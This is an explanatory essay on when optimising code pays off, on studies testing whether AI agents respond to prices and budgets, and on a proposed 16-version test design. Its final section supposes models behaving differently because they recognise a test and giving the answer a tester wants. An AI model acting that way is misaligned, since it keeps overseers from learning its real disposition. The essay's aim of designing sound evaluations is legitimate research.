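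Saving processor time sometimes saves no money. Google Cloud's *Cloud Run pricing* lists 240,000 free processor-seconds a month for services with one type of billing. A program that uses 0.3 processor-seconds per run and runs 500,000 times a month uses 150,000 in total. If the account runs nothing else, that is already free, so cutting it to 50,000 would not change the processor charge.

The same calculation applies when an agent can either do a recurring job itself or write a program for it. *Agentic Compilation (2026)* compares the two for tasks on websites. If the agent does the job itself, every run adds to the model cost, whereas a program needs the model only once, when it is written. If each run by the agent costs 40 cents and writing the program costs $2, the program pays for itself after five runs, unless the website changes and breaks it first.

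### Adding the reviewer's time

Someone usually has to check an optimisation before it goes into use. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a median salary of $135,980 for software developers in May 2025, or about $65 an hour, close to the $60 assumed earlier for a reviewer. At $60 an hour, half an hour of review raises the cost of the three-dollar optimisation to $33 and its break-even point to 8.25 million runs. The busy service then takes four days to break even instead of nine hours, and the hourly job takes more than 900 years.

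Reviewers also spend time on changes they reject. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance changes proposed by agents with 1,130 proposed by humans. Maintainers accepted 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the humans'. If a rejected change takes as long to review as an accepted one, each accepted change from an agent costs about $61 in this example, and the break-even point rises to 15 million runs.

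Faster code can also be harder to maintain. In *SysLLMatic*, the average complexity of a function rose by up to 21% in four of the five applications. If the optimised code needs two more hours of maintenance a year, at $60 an hour, it has to run 30 million times a year to cover the extra $120.

When code runs at very high volume, its running cost can outweigh all of this. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tracked code at Google for a year in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*. Processor use grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for those written mostly by humans, and memory use grew about 8% more. If such functions cost $10 million a year to run, 5% is $500,000, enough to pay for more than 8,000 hours of review. But a function's total resource use also grows when other code calls it more often, so the gap doesn't prove that each call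 came to use more resources.

The AI-written changes also drew 1.92 times as many review comments that the author had to resolve before merging. Part of that difference probably comes from length, since the median AI-written change had 89 lines and the median human one had 33.

### The number of runs as part of the test

Suppose one agent stops after spending 50 cents, and its program takes 0.3 seconds per run. Another spends $3.50 and gets the time down to 0.1 seconds. The table adds the session cost to the running cost, using the same processor-time price as before. The right-hand column includes $30 for the extra review.

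| Runs | Stops early | Optimises | Optimises, with extra review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $3.50 | $33.50 |
| 8,760 (hourly for a year) | $0.55 | $3.52 | $33.52 |
| 750,000 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $35.00 |
| 730 million (two million a day for a year) | $4,380.50 | $1,463.50 | $1,493.50 |

In every row, ranking by session cost puts the agent that stops early first, and ranking by speed puts the agent that optimises first. Neither ranking shows which agent was careful and which was wasteful, because that depends on how many times the code is run. A tester should therefore state the expected number of runs in the task and score the total cost at that number. If an existing benchmark doesn't give one, the tester can report the number of runs at which two agents' total costs are equal, instead of ranking them.

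The calculation also needs both the resources spent on optimising and the saving per run, and published results often lack one of them. In *Identifying and Repairing Energy Smells with Agent Skills*, Mehditabar, Rajput and Sharma (2026) gave Claude models tools for measuring energy and a guide to wasteful coding habits. Of 258 measured repairs to Python functions, 68.6% saved energy, with a median saving of 24.9%. But they do not report how much energy the agents' sessions used, so readers cannot work out how many runs it takes for a repair to save more energy than the agents used. In Peng and colleagues' sample, only about 42% of the performance changes, from agents and humans alike, came with a measured performance figure.

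If a throwaway script later becomes part of a busy service, the tester should still score it using the number of runs the agent could have expected when writing it.

Sometimes nobody knows how often the code will run. Suppose a new program has a 90% chance of being abandoned almost immediately and a 10% chance of running ten million times. The expected number of runs is about one million, above the break-even point of 750,000 (ignoring the cost of review). Optimising at once costs $3 and saves an average of $4, for an expected gain of $1. If the owner instead waits to optimise until the program has run a million times, the expected cost falls to 30 cents and the expected saving only to $3.60, for an expected gain of $3.30. Stopping early is then better, provided that someone tracks how often the program runs.

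## Testing whether models respond to cost or only to the word "efficient"

A model that takes cost into account should write different code for a script that runs once than for a service that runs a million times a day, since only the service is likely to pass the break-even point. A model would write the same kind of code for both if it merely wrote tersely, or sped up its code whenever the prompt contained the word "efficient".

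### The argument from response to cost

This difference suggests a way to separate concern for cost from habits that resemble it:

1. If a model cares about cost, changing which option is cheapest will tend to change which option it chooses.
2. A habit of terseness depends on length, and a reaction to a cue word depends on the word. Neither changes the model's choice when only the costs change.
3. So if a tester changes the costs but keeps the wording and length fixed, and the model switches to the option that is now cheaper, neither habit explains the switch.

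A model that cares about cost can be expected to switch only if it knows the costs and can work out which option is cheaper. A failure to switch is therefore weaker evidence than a switch, because the model may still care about cost.

Keeping the wording fixed is hard because the documentation has to state a price, and a number can itself be a cue. For example, a model may have learned to write faster code whenever it sees "a million". The tester can avoid this by swapping two prices. In the paid-session library example, with its 30-minute wait between batches, suppose that opening a session costs $0.50 and keeping it open costs $0.01 a minute. Staying connected during the wait costs $0.30, which is cheaper than reopening. If the tester swaps the two prices, staying connected costs $15 and reopening costs $0.01. Both versions of the documentation have the same words and numbers, so a model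 that switches from staying connected to reopening must be responding to what the numbers mean.

### How much wording alone changes the code

Cue words can have large effects on generated code. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) gave models 11 programming tasks, each solvable by several algorithms, and added a short line of context that didn't specify an algorithm, such as "Performance Critical: Execution speed is the top priority." They ran 46,535 experiments with 15 model configurations.

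One task was to add up every group of k neighbouring numbers in a list. The fast method, a sliding window, updates the previous total instead of adding up each group from scratch. With no line added to the prompt, about 86% of the programs used this method. The share rose to 97% with a line about speed and fell to 47% with a line about correctness. The size of the list and the cost of running the program stayed the same.

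Even irrelevant context, such as team names, project codes and colour themes, seemed to shift the choice of algorithm, by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 67 points for meaningful context. Chance inflates both figures, because each is based on the largest gap between any two context lines of the same type, usually with only five runs per line. When Narula and colleagues repeated identical prompts at the setting meant to remove randomness, the model still used more than one algorithm in 16.5% of cases. At least half of the comparisons of irrelevant context showed no shift. A test of the word "efficient" therefore needs a placebo, a neutral word in the same position, to show how much the choice varies anyway.

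Wording can also affect whether the code works. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu and colleagues (2026) varied the persuasive tactics in coding prompts, such as putting pressure on the model, and found that they significantly affected the code's correctness but not its number of lines or complexity. In Narula and colleagues' experiments, an academic persona led GPT-5 to try an advanced method for computing Fibonacci numbers in four of five runs, and all four failed. A tester who looked only at working programs would miss such attempts, so it is better to report the choice of method for all programs as well as for the correct ones.

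The amount of detail in the prompt needs to stay fixed too. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that Kimi K3 spent 29.7% more on average, and 115% more on one of the five tasks, when it was given a short description of what the user wanted instead of a full specification. If the prompt that mentions cost also explains the task in more detail, the agent may spend less because of the added detail alone.

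### Choosing tools by price

Several experiments have varied prices or budgets directly. They test which tools an agent uses, not what code it writes, but they come closest to testing whether models respond to cost or only to the word "efficient".

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on completing travel-planning tasks at the lowest total cost. Some tools carry out one step and cost between 15 and 25 units. Others combine several steps and cost the sum of the single-step prices plus or minus a random amount. If two steps cost 18 and 21 units separately, a combined tool priced at 36 saves three units and one priced at 42 wastes three. The prices change from task to task, so a model can't tell from a tool's name whether the tool is a bargain.

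The table shows how often three of the models used exactly the cheapest sequence of tools. It also shows how often a simple rule did so by picking a cheap tool at each step without looking ahead.

| | Five-step tasks | Eight-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| Simple rule | 10.8% | 3.4% |

GPT-5 must have used the prices to get its result, because a preference for short solutions would have led it to use combined tools whenever possible, and about half of those cost more than the separate steps. But the task was to find the cheapest sequence, so the result shows that GPT-5 can respond to cost and leaves open whether it would do so unasked.

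The failures also look like limits on ability. Models did better when the price differences were larger, and models that listed more of the possible sequences while planning found the cheapest one more often. When prices changed unannounced partway through a task, GPT-5's success rate fell by about 20 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest version of this test, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence only 34.9% of the time. These models are from 2025, and current ones may do better.

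In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared agents that could see prices with agents that could not. They took 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a test of tool use, and gave each task 20 tools with random prices between 5 and 50 units per call. The budget was 50 units per task, but the agents could exceed it.

| Model | Prices | Average spending per task | Average price per call | Tasks within budget |
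|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Hidden | 102.1 | 28.2 | 34.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Shown | 43.4 | 24.2 | 67.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | Hidden | 145.8 | 27.8 | 24.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | Shown | 38.1 | 20.1 | 87.6% |

The drop in spending could be a reaction to words such as "cost" and "budget", which might make an agent use fewer tools whatever they cost. The average price per call is more informative, because an agent couldn't work out from those words which tools were cheap. An agent that ignored prices would pay about 27.5 units per call, the middle of the range. Both models paid close to that when the prices were hidden, and chose cheaper tools when they could see the prices.

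The fall in spending overstates this response to price. Dividing spending by price gives roughly 3.6 calls per task for GPT-4.1 mini when prices were hidden and 1.8 when they were visible. For GPT-5 nano, calls fell from about 5.2 to 1.9. Most of the saving therefore came from making fewer calls, which a reaction to the word "budget" would also produce.

Liu, Tian and colleagues also varied the prices of the tools that the benchmark marks as relevant, between a 50% discount and a 50% markup. The success rate of agents that could see the prices changed considerably. This change is hard to interpret, because higher prices make a task harder to finish on a fixed budget even for an agent that responds to them perfectly. Counting how often the agents switched to substitutes would test more directly whether they respond to price.

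### Responding to a budget

An agent can also respond to its budget without spending sensibly. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has 304 tasks with priced actions. In 115 of them, an agent can answer the question only by paying 260 units for a deep-research tool, and the necessary preliminary steps bring the total to about 322 units. With a budget of 202 units, which was too small, GPT-5.4 bought the research in none of the 115 runs. With budgets of 370 and 644 units, which were both large enough, it bought the research in only 1 and 3 of the 115 runs.

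GPT-5.4 spent little, but this was probably not thrift. In 64% to 79% of these runs it made no tool calls at all, so it never found out that the cheap sources lacked the answer. The overall results show why low spending is misleading here:

| Model | Average spending per task | Tasks solved within budget | Approximate cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 3.9% | 2,490 |
| Claude Sonnet | 207 | 24.0% | 860 |
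| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 268 | 17.4% | 1,540 |

Another 72 questions needed only a cheap search, so the agents had no reason to spend more when given a larger budget, but all three models did. When the budget rose from 90 to 480 units, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average spending rose from 116 to 248, and the share of runs in which it bought the unnecessary research rose from 1.4% to 19.4%.

The benchmark also shows why a test needs both tasks that reward spending and tasks that reward saving. A script that was given the correct answers and always bought the research solved 76.3% of all tasks within budget, but only 12.2% of the tasks designed to reward saving.

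In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models' tool calls with the best possible allocation. They scored each model's answer to a question with and without a tool, and took the difference as the value of the call. If the budget covers K calls, the best allocation uses them on the K questions where a call raises the score most.

In one experiment, models had a $10,000 budget for web searches on 500 questions, and the price of a search varied. At $50 a search, the budget covered 200 searches. Most models searched less as the price rose but still tended to exceed the budget. Gemma 3 27B and one version of Qwen3 often overspent even at prices above $50.

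One version of the prompt stated how many more searches the model could afford. Another gave only the price per search, the total budget and the number of searches so far. With a $10,000 budget, for example, a model that has made 120 searches at $50 each has $4,000 left, enough for 80 more. When the models had to work this out themselves, all of them failed to control their spending. Models that respond to a stated limit may therefore stop responding when they have to calculate it from figures in the prompt.

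The models also searched on the wrong questions. On one set of questions, with no budget set, GPT-5.5 searched 32% of the time and scored 0.85, the same as it did without searching. The best allocation would have scored 0.94 with searches on 39% of the questions. That allocation relies on hindsight, and nobody can know in advance exactly which searches will help, so the gap overstates how much better a careful model could do.

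### Costs that agents misjudge

An agent can't properly weigh a cost that it misjudges, and agents are bad at predicting what their own work will cost. Bai and colleagues also asked their eight models to estimate their token use before attempting each software issue. The models could inspect the project and run commands before answering. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so even those estimates accounted for only about 15% of the variation.

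All eight models underestimated how many tokens they would use, especially input tokens. An agent that estimates a job at 50 cents when it will cost $2 may start work it would have declined at the true price, even if it is careful about cost.

Some of the error is unavoidable because token use varies widely between runs on the same issue, but a trial run can make estimates more accurate. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* used a single 11-cent trial run to predict what a new task would cost under other specifications and effort settings. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without the trial run. The result covers only five tasks and one model.

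A test of disposition is therefore better if it varies running costs that the model can calculate from given figures, rather than session costs that it has to guess.

### A crossed design for generated code

No published test appears to vary cost and cue words independently and examine the code that models write. The experiments by Narula and colleagues come closest, but they varied the context, not the cost. The following design is a proposal.

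Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the coordinates of an address through a paid service. Nine in ten requests repeat an earlier address. The function can call the service every time, which takes less code, or save the answers in a cache, a store of earlier results that costs $1 a day. The costs appear either in the prompt or in a deployment file, which tells the hosting system how to run the program:

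```yaml
requests_per_day: 1000000
repeated_requests: 90%
service_price: $0.10 per thousand calls
cache_price: $1.00 per day
```

The tester changes the number of requests from a million a day to one, and the price from $0.10 per thousand calls to $0.10 per million. Only one of the four combinations justifies the cache:

| Requests per day | Service price | Daily cost without cache | Daily cost with cache |
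|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 per million | Almost nothing | $1.00 |
| 1 | $0.10 per thousand | $0.0001 | $1.00 |
| 1 million | $0.10 per million | $0.10 | $1.01 |
| 1 million | $0.10 per thousand | $100.00 | $11.00 |

A model that reacts only to the volume or only to the price will get at least one combination of the two wrong. The tester also asks for either "an efficient function" or "a working function", with the neutral word "working" as a control. Two volumes, two prices, two words and two places for the cost information give 16 versions of the task.

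Concern for cost, a reaction to the word and a habit of terseness predict different changes in how often the model adds the cache:

| Change to the task | Concern for cost | Reaction to "efficient" | Terseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and price both become high | Adds the cache | No change | No change |
| Only one of them becomes high | No change | No change | No change |
| "Working" becomes "efficient" | Little or no change | Adds the cache | No change |
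| Costs move from the prompt to the deployment file | Same choices, if the model reads the file | No change | No change |
| Cache price rises to $1,000 a day, with volume and price high | Drops the cache | No change | No change |

The bottom row is an extra check for models that add a cache whenever the prompt contains a large number. The volume is still a million requests a day, but the cache now costs $1,000 to save $90.

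A real model may show a mixture of these patterns, so the design combines every volume and price with both words. Suppose that a model asked for "working" code adds the cache in 10% of runs where the cache wastes money and 60% of runs where it saves money. When asked for "efficient" code, the model adds it in 70% and 75% of those runs. The difference between the two rates, which measures the model's response to cost, falls from 50 percentage points to five. A test that always asked for efficient code would almost entirely miss the 50-point response. At one request a day, the word "efficient" would often lead the model to spend $1 to save a fraction of a cent.

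With 50 runs per version, a share near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, which is small enough to detect effects of this size. Testing all 16 versions would take 800 runs per model and cost about $90 at 11 cents a run. The tester would have to repeat this on several tasks, because Narula and colleagues found that the strength of a cue varied greatly between tasks.

### Obedience, ability and recognising a test

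A model that reacts to a stated price may be obeying an implied instruction to save money. Putting the costs only in the deployment file partly addresses this problem. If the prompt doesn't mention cost and the model still adds the cache only when it saves money, no explicit request explains the choice. The model may have inferred that the user would want to save money, but to whoever pays the bill, acting on that inference counts as being careful about cost. The file version can therefore show that a model responds to cost without being asked, though it can't show why.

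A model may also fail to respond to cost because it can't calculate the cost or write the cheaper code. After the main test, the tester can give the model the same figures in a new session and ask which option is cheaper, then ask it to write the version with a cache. Narula and colleagues found that, of the methods they tested, naming the algorithm most reliably controlled which one the model used. If the model can do both tasks but left out the cache in the main test, when it would have saved $89 a day, inability is an unlikely explanation.

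The model may still have failed to notice that cost was relevant, since a direct question draws attention to cost. A log of the files the model opened would show whether it saw the figures. These checks narrow the explanation to inattention or indifference, but can't fully separate the two.

Models may also economise only because they recognise that they are being tested. The test is less obvious when the prices appear among many other settings in a realistic project than when the model is given a list of priced tools. Comparing the 16 versions also cancels out any effect of recognition that is the same in all of them. But a model that recognises the test could work out which answer the tester wants in each version, and its results would then look the same as those of a model that is concerned about cost.

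Better evidence on that point would have to come from ordinary work. For instance, when a provider changes its prices, researchers could compare the code that the same model wrote for similar projects before and after the change. The new prices would have to appear in the project or its documentation, since the model couldn't respond to the change without that information.
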